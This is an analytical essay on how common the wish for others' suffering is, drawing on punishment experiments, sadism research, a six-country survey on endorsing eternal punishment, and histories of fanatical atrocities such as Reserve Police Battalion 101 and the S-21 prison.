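Some people will also pay to harm those who have just helped them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had 1,120 people, in 16 groups of subjects from places as different as Boston, Minsk and Muscat, play a game in which four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens, but the four together received 1.6. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could punish them, paying one token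 for every three they took from another player.

As most researchers had expected, players punished freeloaders. But in many places they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. Players in Boston and Nottingham did very little of this, while some other groups punished generous contributors as heavily as freeloaders. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against things like dodging taxes and fares.

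Revenge is the most likely motive for much of this. A freeloader who lost tokens in one round could suspect the generous players and punish them in the next. Punishment also takes three tokens from the victim for every one the punisher spends, so it improves the punisher's relative position. And some people may resent a generous player for making them look bad.

Sadism probably explains some antisocial punishment. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that people with higher sadism scores do more of it in a game played only once, where revenge for an earlier round is impossible. But a fixed proportion of sadists in every population would not easily explain the large differences between countries, which look more like differences in how much people trust strangers and institutions. A trait that is uncommon in one society could also be common in another, and most research on sadism comes from Western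 students, so it is hard to judge how rare sadism is worldwide.

### How many perpetrators enjoy cruelty?

Students in a laboratory may differ from people who commit real atrocities. In *Evil* (1997), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister argued that brutality inflicted on innocent victims for pleasure is largely a myth. He thought that most violence comes from ordinary motives such as ambition, lust, fear, pride and idealism, and that most perpetrators do not enjoy what they do, at least at first. He estimated that about 5 or 6% do enjoy it.

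Baumeister based this figure on his reading of experiments about how people justify small wrongs, accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers, and earlier research such as Hans Toch's interviews with violent men. Only a small minority of the men Toch interviewed seemed to hurt people for pleasure. Nobody has found out what a random sample of the world's perpetrators felt, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Perpetrators have reasons to hide their enjoyment, and victims may mistake indifference for enjoyment. So 5% is an informed guess, and the true figure could plausibly be 2% or 15%.

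The estimate also depends on the crime. Foulkes cites studies in which arousal at the victim's suffering motivated between 19% and 40% of the sexual crimes examined. The range is wide because those studies looked at offenders already caught for serious crimes, and because specialists have often disagreed about which offenders are sadists. Still, these figures are several times Baumeister's.

Neither number measures how common sadism is in the general population. Sadists are a smaller share of the population than of perpetrators if they are more likely than others to commit atrocities, but they could be a larger share if they mostly get their enjoyment from gossip and computer games.

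Baumeister's phrase "at least at first" is important because people may come to enjoy cruelty with repetition. In *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, Baumeister and Campbell (1999) distinguish sadism from the satisfaction of violence as a thrill that relieves boredom or as a response to wounded pride. They propose an opponent-process model of sadism, in which the body answers a strong feeling with an opposite one to restore its balance. A new parachutist feels terror and then relief, and after many jumps the terror fades while the relief grows into exhilaration. Similarly, a man who tortures someone for the first time may feel sick, and then feel a faint pleasure as the sickness passes. If he keeps doing it, the disgust may weaken and the pleasure grow until he looks forward to it.

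Testing this hypothesis directly would be unethical. But if it is right, the number of people who want others to suffer isn't fixed, because some people would come to enjoy hurting others by doing it repeatedly. A ruler with complete power over his prisoners could do this for as long as he liked, even though a survey taken before he came to power would have counted him among the 93%.

### Extreme, lasting and mass suffering

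In Buckels and colleagues' experiments, the harshest thing participants could do to someone was play five seconds of loud noise. In the money games, it was to take away a few pounds or dollars. The questionnaires cover worse harms, but mostly in general terms like "hurting people", which could mean anything from making a sarcastic remark to burning someone at the stake. None of these measures tests whether anyone wants suffering that is extreme, lasts for years, or happens to millions of people. They also don't test for the unconditional preference for suffering described earlier.

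Such wishes are probably much rarer than everyday sadism. Siamro and Jordan's subjects agreed less as the cruelty became more active. If agreement keeps falling as the cruelty gets worse, very few people would want mass torture. Some people certainly do want others to suffer for its own sake, since criminals have kidnapped strangers and tortured them in secret for no other apparent reason.

Surveys could not easily measure how rare this wish is. Suppose researchers asked a random sample of 37,000 people whether they wanted millions tormented forever, and all of them sincerely said no. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share could still be as high as one in 12,000, or about 650,000 people worldwide. Some people would also answer carelessly. If 4% of the sample did so and half of those ticked "yes", 2% would appear to want eternal torment even if nobody did. Such a survey therefore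 couldn't distinguish a world where one person in a thousand has this wish from a world where one in a million does. If one person chosen at random ruled everything, the risk of a ruler with this wish would be a thousand times greater in the first world.

The inference also assumes that people would want the same things if they had great power. Hardly anyone has ever been able to cause vast suffering without giving anything up or fearing the consequences, so most people have never found out whether they would want to. The little evidence available comes from the money games, in which concealment alone more than doubled the share of destructive players. Those players destroyed only small sums, and nobody knows whether concealment would also make more people willing to torture.

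## How many people want wrongdoers to suffer, and without limit?

Many people who would never hurt an innocent stranger still want some wrongdoers to suffer. If they want this as retribution and not to deter others, they want suffering for its own sake, and the first premise of MacAskill's argument is false as it stands. A defender can still make the narrower claim that few people want anyone to suffer without limit. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, tested something close to this claim in six countries. In each country, between 11% and 25% of the respondents whose answers they accepted consistently endorsed unbearable pain that never ends.

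Kant gave an extreme example of a retributive preference in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). If the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, he wrote, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Kant thought justice required the execution even though it could not protect the islanders, whose society was about to end.

### Desert and deterrence

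Asking people why they want to punish criminals doesn't reveal much, because they tend to agree with every respectable reason. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, instead gave people crimes to judge and varied the details. In their first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime. Some read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, the man always embezzled, but he either sent the money to the company's underpaid overseas factory workers or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. These details affect what the offender deserves.

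The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, both of which matter for deterrence. If the police catch only one embezzler in ten, the penalty has to be much harsher to deter others, and a sentence that nobody hears about can't deter anyone else.

Students responded to desert and ignored deterrence. On a severity scale from 1 to 7, their punishments averaged 4.1 for offenders who deserved less and 5.4 for those who deserved more, or several months in jail compared with slightly more than a year. Changing the details relevant to deterrence moved the averages by only about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. In the third study, with 351 participants, people said they strongly preferred deterrence as a theory of punishment, but their sentences still seemed to depend only on desert. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives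 for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported that people gave longer sentences for more serious crimes but not for criminals who were more likely to offend again.

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, told participants only that someone had committed a crime and let them choose which categories of information about it to see. They were drawn to information about what the criminal deserved. In a further experiment, according to The Psychologist, students got a random selection of information, and those who received details relevant to retribution tended to be more confident in their sentences. Three later online studies in Western Europe changed the task to make it a harder test of the theory. This affected the results a good deal, but retribution remained the most important motive in all three.

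People may not realise how retributive they are. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples in which people supported laws designed for deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws. Carlsmith and colleagues also cite research in which people who defended the death penalty as a deterrent did not change their minds when they saw strong evidence that it doesn't deter.

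These experiments are better evidence that people neglect deterrence than that they want suffering. Someone who cares only about prevention also has a reason to punish serious crimes more harshly, because preventing a poisoned river justifies a harsher penalty than preventing a small theft. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher whom the researchers treat as the main advocate of deterrence, made this one of his rules of punishment. The students may also have copied the sentences they thought a court would give. And they could choose only the severity of the punishment and the length of the jail term, and a person can think a harsh sentence is fitting without hoping that the prisoner is miserable.

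A study of attitudes to torture is more direct evidence of whether people want others to suffer. Nieman Watchdog, a journalism site at Harvard, reports that people's answers about torture and about punishment correlated at 0.65, and that both depended more on what they thought the person deserved than on whether torture would be useful. Some of those who defend torture as a way of getting information may therefore want retribution. If so, more people want cruelty as an end, and fewer as a means, than their stated reasons suggest.

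### Punishing someone who never finds out

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed deterrence by letting people punish someone in secret. In their game, two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by between two and six. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half of what one of the players had sent him, and a computer decided what the other got back. One of the two players, the punisher, received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings. Every 10 centimes the punisher spent reduced them by 20.

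In the open condition, the trustee would get a letter telling him whether the punisher had punished him. In the hidden condition, he would just get less money in the post and could not work out why, because he didn't know how much he had started with or how much the computer had given back. The 111 punishers, all men with an average age of 23, each played 54 games, every time with different people.

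Even in secret, participants punished fair trustees less than those who had returned nothing. The difference was medium when the punishment was hidden (Cohen's d = 0.61) and large when it was open (d = 1.08). Envy or spite can't explain all of the hidden punishment, because participants punished trustees more for choosing to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice for them. Participants punished less when the trustee had cheated the other player instead of the punisher, and the evidence that they still spent more on secretly punishing cheats than fair trustees was borderline (p = .052).

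Afterwards, the punishers rated retribution as a weak motive, at 1.75 out of 5, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Those who rated retribution higher had not punished more in secret (the correlation was 0.017). Surveys that ask people about their motives may therefore greatly understate retribution, because people don't recognise this motive in themselves or don't like to admit it.

But a trustee who never learns that he was punished hardly suffers from having a few francs less. The punishers paid to make a cheat worse off, which is closer to spite than to a wish for pain. They paid more when the trustee would find out. They may have wanted him to feel bad, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge, but they could equally have wanted to teach him a lesson.

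Krasnow (2016) offers a rival explanation of why people punish those who have wronged someone else. When punishers don't know how a person would treat them, they infer it from how that person treats others, and they punish accordingly. When they do know, they respond more to how that person treats them. Krasnow concludes that punishment evolved to protect the punisher's own interests. This is compatible with the retributive reading, since people can want something for its own sake even if the desire evolved for another reason, just as most people eat cake because they like it, not to store energy. But it suggests that people care most about wrongs that might affect them, so a ruler with nothing to fear might care less about the sins of strangers, though rulers often see threats everywhere.

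### Does proportion limit retribution?

Philosophers who defend retribution usually limit it too. Kant wanted punishment to be proportional to a criminal's "internal wickedness", and he insisted that even a murderer's execution must be free of maltreatment. Carlsmith and colleagues describe proportionality as the central rule of just deserts theory. On this view, torturing a thief is wrong because he would suffer more than he deserves. Some retributivists add that criminals deserve condemnation or loss of liberty, not pain as such.

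Courts loosely apply a similar rule. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned a sentence of life without parole for a man who wrote a bad cheque for $100. Twenty years later it upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a man who stole three golf clubs. Both men had several earlier convictions.

Ordinary people seem fairly moderate too. The Princeton students could choose anything up to life imprisonment, and they gave the worse offenders slightly more than a year. People also largely agree about which crimes are worse. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein discuss "empirical desert", a theory developed by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and his co-authors. The theory recommends that sentences follow the public's views about desert, because people are readier to obey a law they find morally credible. This would be frightening if most people wanted torture. Althaus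 and colleagues also think that most people want to punish only a fairly small group of serious wrongdoers, and don't want them to suffer extremely or forever.

However, people who agree on which crimes are worse may still disagree about how much suffering the worst ones deserve. English courts once sentenced traitors to hanging, drawing and quartering, and Chinese executioners cut some criminals apart slowly. Many people at the time presumably thought these punishments were proportionate. Proportionality also doesn't limit punishment if a crime is considered infinitely serious. Some medieval theologians argued that an offence against an infinite God is infinitely serious, so endless punishment is proportionate.

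Keeping punishments proportionate doesn't limit how many people suffer them, either. About one person in 700 is in prison today. In Althaus and Gloor's imaginary future with 10³⁵ individuals, the same rate would mean more than 10³² prisoners, over ten million times the number of unhappy individuals in their example of an s-risk. This isn't a forecast, since many prisoners' lives are bearable and such a rich civilisation might have very little crime. But a widely shared wish for harsh, limited punishment could still cause astronomical suffering if the population were large enough.

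### Who would create a hell?

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. One was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

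Because many people gave inconsistent answers, the researchers counted only those who met three conditions at once. A participant had to:

- agree with the statement, by choosing 5 or higher;
- choose "Forever" as the length of time for which the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, from options that began with "Not at all" and included minutes, hours and millions of years;
- say that at least 1% of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever.

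For each statement, the table shows the share of participants who met all three conditions, out of the 1,084 whose answers the researchers accepted.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

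More than half of the 1,084 participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or more than 80 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7% or higher, which is well over 500 million people. Some participants may have had only a few thousand people in mind and chosen 1% because it was the smallest step above zero on the slider. That can't explain the answers of 7% or more, although people often struggle to imagine how many individuals a percentage stands for.

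### Why the researchers excluded two thirds of the answers

Althaus and colleagues excluded almost 2,000 participants. They dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, did not say that they had answered with complete honesty, or gave no valid age. The survey also asked what share of people deserve extremely happy lives and, three questions later, what share deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

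The exclusions made a big difference to the answers to individual questions. Before them, a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Afterward, a quarter of those remaining said at least 10%.

The combined measure changed much less, whether the researchers used looser or stricter rules. Their strictest sample included only the 748 people who were also fluent in the survey's language and whose written comments showed they had taken it seriously. Results from this sample were similar, though somewhat less retributive.

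Random clicking can't explain the combined results. Someone who answers at random has a three in seven chance of agreeing with a statement and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and will almost certainly choose 1% or more on the slider. The chance of meeting all three conditions is therefore about 4%, so even if everyone had answered at random, the results would have been well below 11%.

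But careless people don't always answer at random. Someone who agrees with everything and drags every slider to the right would meet all three conditions. The rule about percentages catches the most obvious cases, because 100% and 100% add up to 200%, but milder ones could get through. The Pakistani sample seems to have had this problem. Only 13% of participants there passed the checks, and even those who did gave inconsistent answers. About 51% of them agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions.

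Nobody knows what the excluded respondents want. If none of them wanted eternal punishment, the shares among everyone surveyed would be about a third of the published ones, or roughly 4–9%, and 1.4% in Pakistan. That probably undercounts the people who want it, since those who fail attention checks are not obviously kinder than those who pass. But even these lower figures assume that everyone counted meant what they said.

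### What agreement might mean

Althaus and colleagues suspect that some participants, reading fast to earn more per hour, took the question to be whether they were for or against evil people and answered that they were strongly against them. The threshold for agreement was also low, since 5 is only one step above the middle of the scale. Some participants may have thought of hell as a deterrent, in which case they wanted suffering only as a means and would be just as satisfied with an empty hell that everyone believed in.

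The differences between countries are hard to interpret. The researchers used professional translators, but a word like "evil" may still suggest different people in different languages. They also recruited the British and American participants through the online platform Prolific and the others through Positly. On the statement about hell alone, 18–20% of the Prolific participants agreed, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. Some of that gap may come from the platforms rather than the countries.

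Online participants are not typical of their countries either. In the American sample from Prolific, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in a sample from Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the one in representative surveys. The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly across the countries, each country had about 180, and a true figure of 9% or 19% could have produced a result of 14%.

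Most importantly, saying yes in a survey has no consequences. A person with the power to create such a system would have time to think about it, would probably hear objections, and might have to watch it work. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) by describing in detail how he would like to torture Hitler, until every moment feels like an eternity in hell, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on the fantasy. Many of the survey's participants might say the same, although Althaus and colleagues fear that powerful AI could make acting on such a wish as easy as answering a question.

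Even a large discount would leave the wish far more common than the one person in a thousand assumed earlier for illustration. Suppose that only 1% of people would really create a system of endless pain if they could. If a hundred randomly chosen people each got a separate part of the universe, the chance that at least one had this wish would be about 63%, compared with roughly 10% if the share were one in a thousand. The survey doesn't measure what people would do, so it can't show whether the real share is as high as 1%. But it makes it hard to be confident that the share is as low as one in a thousand.

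### Sadists, fanatics and everyone else

People with higher sadism scores were only slightly more likely to want to create hell. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in sadism account for about 6% of the differences in people's rankings on the hell statement. Althaus and colleagues measured sadism with a short version of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality, which they chose because none of its statements mentions people who deserve to suffer. Most of the wish for eternal punishment therefore seems to come from something other than enjoying cruelty, and a count of sadists would miss many people who want such punishment.

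Statements that reflect ideological fanaticism (dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and readiness to use any means) had somewhat higher correlations, from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the view that society should always follow the participant's core beliefs, whether or not others agree. The belief that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted had a correlation of about 0.32. Certainty could plausibly make punishment harsher, because people who accept that they might be wrong about who is evil have a reason to avoid irreversible punishment.

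These correlations may be too high. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so they would score higher on hell, sadism and fanaticism even if the three were unrelated. The correlations also don't establish cause. For instance, a harsh upbringing or a violent environment could make people both more certain and more punitive.

### Doctrines of hell

Christianity and Islam have more than four billion followers, and the scriptures of both describe terrible punishments after death. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus speaks of "eternal punishment". The Quran says that God will replace the burnt skins of those who reject his revelations, so that they keep feeling the fire. The survey results do not fit neatly with the idea that such texts lead people to want a hell. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was in the group with higher results, while Pakistan, where most people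 are Muslims, was in the lower group with the US and the UK.

Believing in hell is also very different from wanting to build one. Both religions teach that God alone judges the dead, and most believers would regard a human attempt to do so as blasphemy. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed creating a hell with technology. A notorious passage in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* says that the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked, but it explains that they rejoice in God's justice and their own deliverance, and only indirectly in the pain.

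Many believers don't accept endless torment. Some Christians hold that God will eventually save everyone, and others that the unsaved cease to exist. Sufism, one of Islam's oldest traditions, emphasises divine mercy over retribution. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the closest thing to hell is Naraka, where souls stay only until they have exhausted their bad karma.

People who believe in hell often try to keep others out of it. *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* (AgentMa, 2025) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Eric Sampson that anyone worried about unlikely catastrophes should also worry that trillions of people might go to hell. Sampson treats hell as a disaster to prevent and suggests giving money to missionaries as one way to reduce the risk.

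To answer the statement about hell, believers had to imagine a world in which God has left evil unpunished. Some may have agreed with it as a way of saying that God's justice is right, without thinking of taking over his role. The statement about creating a system of pain mentions neither God nor hell, and slightly fewer people met all the conditions for it. The drop is too small to suggest that piety explains most of the answers.

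Believers who think God expects their help are the most likely to act on such a wish. Some religious movements have tried to make prophecies come true. The Islamic State, for example, valued the Syrian town of Dabiq highly because a saying attributed to Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. Althaus and colleagues speculate that a fanatic with advanced technology might decide to make heaven and hell real. He would have to ignore his religion's teachings about judgement, but a ruler who already wanted to torture his enemies might welcome a religious excuse.

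## Can ideological hatred do what individual sadism does not?

Baumeister guessed that about one perpetrator in twenty enjoys cruelty. A regime that could recruit only such people would soon run short of guards and executioners, but an ideology can convince ordinary people that some group is evil and that harming it is a duty. So even if few individuals want suffering for its own sake, we may learn little from that about what a movement will do. There is strong evidence that fanatical movements kill on an enormous scale, but weaker evidence that they want their victims to suffer and to go on suffering.

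### The three features of fanaticism

The survey linked the wish for a hell to the three features of fanaticism described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*: certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil (which the essay calls Manichean tribalism), and readiness to use any means. Each feature weakens something that normally limits punishment.

The retributive ruler described earlier would let his prisoner go if someone else turned out to have committed the murder, but a fanatic's certainty makes it hard for him to discover such a mistake. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right. A Khmer Rouge slogan held that Angkar ("the Organisation", the party's name for itself) could not make mistakes. If that were true, everyone Angkar arrested would be guilty, and a prisoner who protested his innocence would be lying.

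Tribalism removes the limit on who is seen as deserving punishment. Ordinary retribution responds to what a person did, so most people have nothing to fear from it. If guilt comes from belonging to a race or class, a child can be guilty, and no apology or prison sentence will change that. The guilty group also tends to grow. Stalin executed fellow communists as Trotskyists, and the Islamic State murdered other Muslims for not being pious enough.

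The third feature removes the rules that stop people from acting on their hatred. Some fanatics even treat mercy as a vice. In 1794 Robespierre, a leader of the French revolutionary Terror, said, "To punish the oppressors of humanity is clemency; to forgive them is cruelty". A guard who believes this will probably see his own pity as weakness.

Althaus and colleagues think the most dangerous fanaticism requires certainty, hatred and a willingness to use violence. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who holds Nazi views but revises them when the evidence goes against him, so he might stop being a Nazi. Someone who is certain and willing to use violence but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but rejects violence does little to act on that hatred.

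### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues support their case with a list of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed 266 million, and the ten worst account for 181 million, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

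They also classified every event with more than 500,000 deaths by the motive and type of regime behind it. These events killed about 253 million people.

| Who was responsible | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes, whatever their motive | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes, whatever their motive | 76 million | 30% |

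About 39 million deaths fall in neither of the first two rows, presumably because the motives were too mixed to classify. Democracies were responsible for less than 3%.

Several choices affect these numbers. The list includes only deliberate killing, and so excludes accidental famines and pandemics. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the view that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but not the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which are attributed to deluded ideas about farming. The Second World War is split into three entries. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven. The total for the Taiping Rebellion includes deaths from disease and hunger, and only about half the victims died by direct violence. These choices don't overturn the finding that fanaticism played a part in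 most of the killing, but the 69% is a judgement by people who say they aren't historians.

Fanaticism is harder to separate from unchecked power. Totalitarian regimes caused almost 80% of the deaths attributed to fanatics, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the beliefs or the lack of restraint did more of the harm. Althaus and colleagues answer that the beliefs came first. Hitler had set out all three features in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. This is good reason to think that fanatics build totalitarian states. But plenty of fanatics have never come close to gaining power, and a list of atrocities leaves out the fanatical movements that killed few people.

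### Conquerors, famines and liberal states

Some readers of the essay doubted that fanaticism deserves so much of the blame. One pointed to the Mongol conquests, whose leaders wanted an empire and did not regard their enemies as evil. This reader thought that ideology often accompanies conflicts that would have happened anyway, and that an imbalance of power is the more basic cause. The reader made an exception for atrocities like Stalin's Great Purge, which were useless even to the people who ordered them.

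Althaus and colleagues replied that Genghis Khan may have believed Heaven had destined him to rule, though the reader noted that the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. They also pointed out that the United States was overwhelmingly powerful between about 1990 and 2015, a fairly peaceful period, so it matters who holds the power. Their best answer is that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. Mongol armies often spared cities that surrendered at once. Conquerors can kill on a mass scale without sadism or ideology, but they are unlikely to cause an agential s-risk unless they use torture as a threat.

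A second objection is that counting only deliberate deaths guarantees that fanaticism will look important. The paper's reply is that people also kill deliberately for land or money, as in the Congo, and that including famines would not change the picture much. The famines of British India killed about 25 to 30 million people, and adding these and the Great Leap Forward would bring the total to about 313 million. The fanatical share would then be 65% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, and 56% if it does not. Another reason the paper gives for setting neglect aside is that advanced technology could end hunger and disease, after which the remaining suffering would increasingly be suffering that someone chose. That is plausible for hunger, which almost everyone would like to end, but less obvious for suffering that is a by-product of something people want.

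The third objection came from an Indonesian sociologist, who argued that ideology can be most dangerous when its followers see it as plain reason. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist purge in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that called themselves liberal. The authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but they blamed a fanatical anti-communism that had all three features and said the governments involved had betrayed liberal principles. Other readers pointed out that communists similarly say Stalin betrayed theirs. The authors replied that the CIA had to hide its operations from Congress because they violated the system's own rules, whereas a party that abolishes independent courts no longer has to hide what it does.

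This dispute matters for the statistics, because if the label "fanatical" applies to Cold War officials in Washington, it could apply to almost any brutal cause. The 69% figure would then show little more than that people who commit atrocities for a cause believe in it strongly. Counting those officials as fanatics would also suggest that fanaticism can take hold in people who see themselves as its opponents, which would make it more common than a list of notorious ideologies implies.

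### Ordinary men

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, is the best-known study of how ordinary people become mass killers. It describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from the Hamburg area, many of them too old for the army. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. The battalion killed roughly 1,500 people that day, though some men slipped away or asked for other duties once the shooting had begun.

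By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp. If one in twenty enjoyed it, as in Baumeister's estimate, that would be 25 men, far too few to do all this without the others. Browning estimated that between 10 and 20% of the men avoided killing. A group of eager killers grew over time, and the largest group did whatever their superiors asked without volunteering for more. Browning gave most weight to conformity as an explanation, since refusing meant leaving the killing to one's comrades. The men who refused suffered no serious punishment.

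Browning relied mainly on interrogations by prosecutors in the 1960s, which probably understate the men's hatred. Under German law, racial hatred was one of the base motives that could make a killing count as murder, so a policeman who admitted to it would have incriminated himself. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. He pointed to cruelty that no order required, such as beating and mocking people on the way to their graves. Most historians have found his account too simple, but he was right that obedience alone doesn't explain the beatings.

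Both explanations suggest that atrocities can be organised without many sadists, but they differ on whether the killers wanted their victims to suffer. On Browning's account, most did not. Many were sick or shaken after Józefów and drank heavily that evening. They became used to killing, which fits Baumeister's idea that the disgust fades, but that does not mean they came to want it.

The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard also thinks that perpetrators need not feel intense hatred. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), he estimates that mass killings have taken between 80 and 200 million lives since the start of the twentieth century, and treats them as a radicalised form of security politics, in which the killers, or the officials who direct them, come to believe that the victims are dangerous. Someone who kills for this reason wants to end the danger and gains nothing from the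 victims' pain.

### Do perpetrators feel morally right?

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further than Browning, claiming in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that people hurt others because they feel they ought to. Rai writes in the Quartz article *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality* that they examined records of war, torture, genocide and homicide from many cultures and found that perpetrators generally felt they were doing the right thing.

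If this is correct, a sincere conscience is little protection against atrocities. But the claim depends on a very broad idea of morality. According to the review in Times Higher Education, this idea covers an armed robber who wants to raise his standing with his peers or get even with his rivals. Most people would call those motives pride or revenge. The theory counts violence as moral whether people find it regrettable but necessary or satisfying in itself, so we can't use it to estimate how often perpetrators want suffering as an end. In *The prevailing wisdom*, a chapter of the book, Fiske and Rai (2014) also accept that people usually have many motives at once, some pushing towards violence and others against it.

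*How to end violent motives* (2018), a blog post about the book, summarises its argument that punishment makes moral sense only if the victim is human enough to be guilty and to feel pain. Many psychologists have instead thought that killers first learn to see their victims as animals or objects. A man who thinks of a people as vermin has little reason to do more than get rid of them, but a man who thinks of them as traitors may want them to know what they did and to suffer for it. If so, propaganda that presents a people as guilty carries a greater risk of prolonged torture than propaganda that presents them as vermin.

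Propaganda usually mixes the two, however. The Nazis called Jews both a disease and a conspiracy. In the six-country survey by Althaus and colleagues, people who agreed with dehumanising statements were somewhat more likely to want to create hell (a correlation of 0.21), so the two attitudes often go together even though they seem to conflict.

### Wanting a group gone and wanting it to suffer

Althaus and colleagues measure deliberate deaths partly because they think such deaths reveal what people want for its own sake. But a killing usually shows only that the killer wanted the victim dead, perhaps only because he was in the way. Death also ends the victim's suffering. They partly acknowledge this problem, writing that torture is plausibly the harm most relevant to astronomical suffering and that they counted deaths because deaths are easier to measure.

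Most of the campaigns on their list had aims that did not require lasting pain. The Taiping rebels wanted to cleanse the world of "demons". The Nazi leadership wanted a Europe without Jews. When mass shootings distressed the shooters, the SS turned increasingly to gas, partly to spare the killers, and it was largely indifferent to the victims' pain. Guards in the camps were often cruel and sometimes enjoyed it, but the policy would have succeeded just as well if every victim had died in their sleep.

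A regime that wants obedience is different, because it needs its victims alive. By one account, North Korea has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million inhabitants live in misery, and nearly half are malnourished. This suffering has lasted for generations and could continue for as long as the regime does. But the regime mostly wants to survive and be obeyed, and would presumably accept a population that was both happy and obedient. It uses cruelty to control people, and would have no need for it if there were an easier way.

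The best evidence that some fanatics want suffering for its own sake comes from torture that went beyond any practical purpose. Althaus and colleagues argue that the suffering in the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and Tuol Sleng often seemed more intense and extensive than deterrence, interrogation or control required. They infer that retribution was also a motive.

From 1975 to 1979, the Khmer Rouge ran a prison known as S-21 at Tuol Sleng, a former school in Phnom Penh. At least 12,000 people were held there, and only a handful survived. Interrogators tortured prisoners, often for weeks, into writing confessions that they had spied for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam. The torture was close to useless for learning facts. Most of the confessions were absurd, and the prison's commander, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, told a tribunal in 2009 that he had never believed they were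 more than 40% true.

The torture at S-21 still had a use for the party. The historian David Chandler argues in *Voices from S-21* (1999) that the leaders wanted written proof of the conspiracies they already believed in. Interrogators' notes contain instructions to use torture to get answers, and warnings against doing it for amusement or out of anger. If a prisoner died before finishing his confession, that counted as a failure, and the interrogator might himself be arrested. Once the confession was complete, the guards took the prisoner away and killed him. So the torture had an end point, which it would not have had if the aim had been endless pain for its own sake. To explain the behavior of the staff, who were mostly very young, Chandler draws on obedience, fear and the power of a closed institution, and he thinks most people would be capable of the same.

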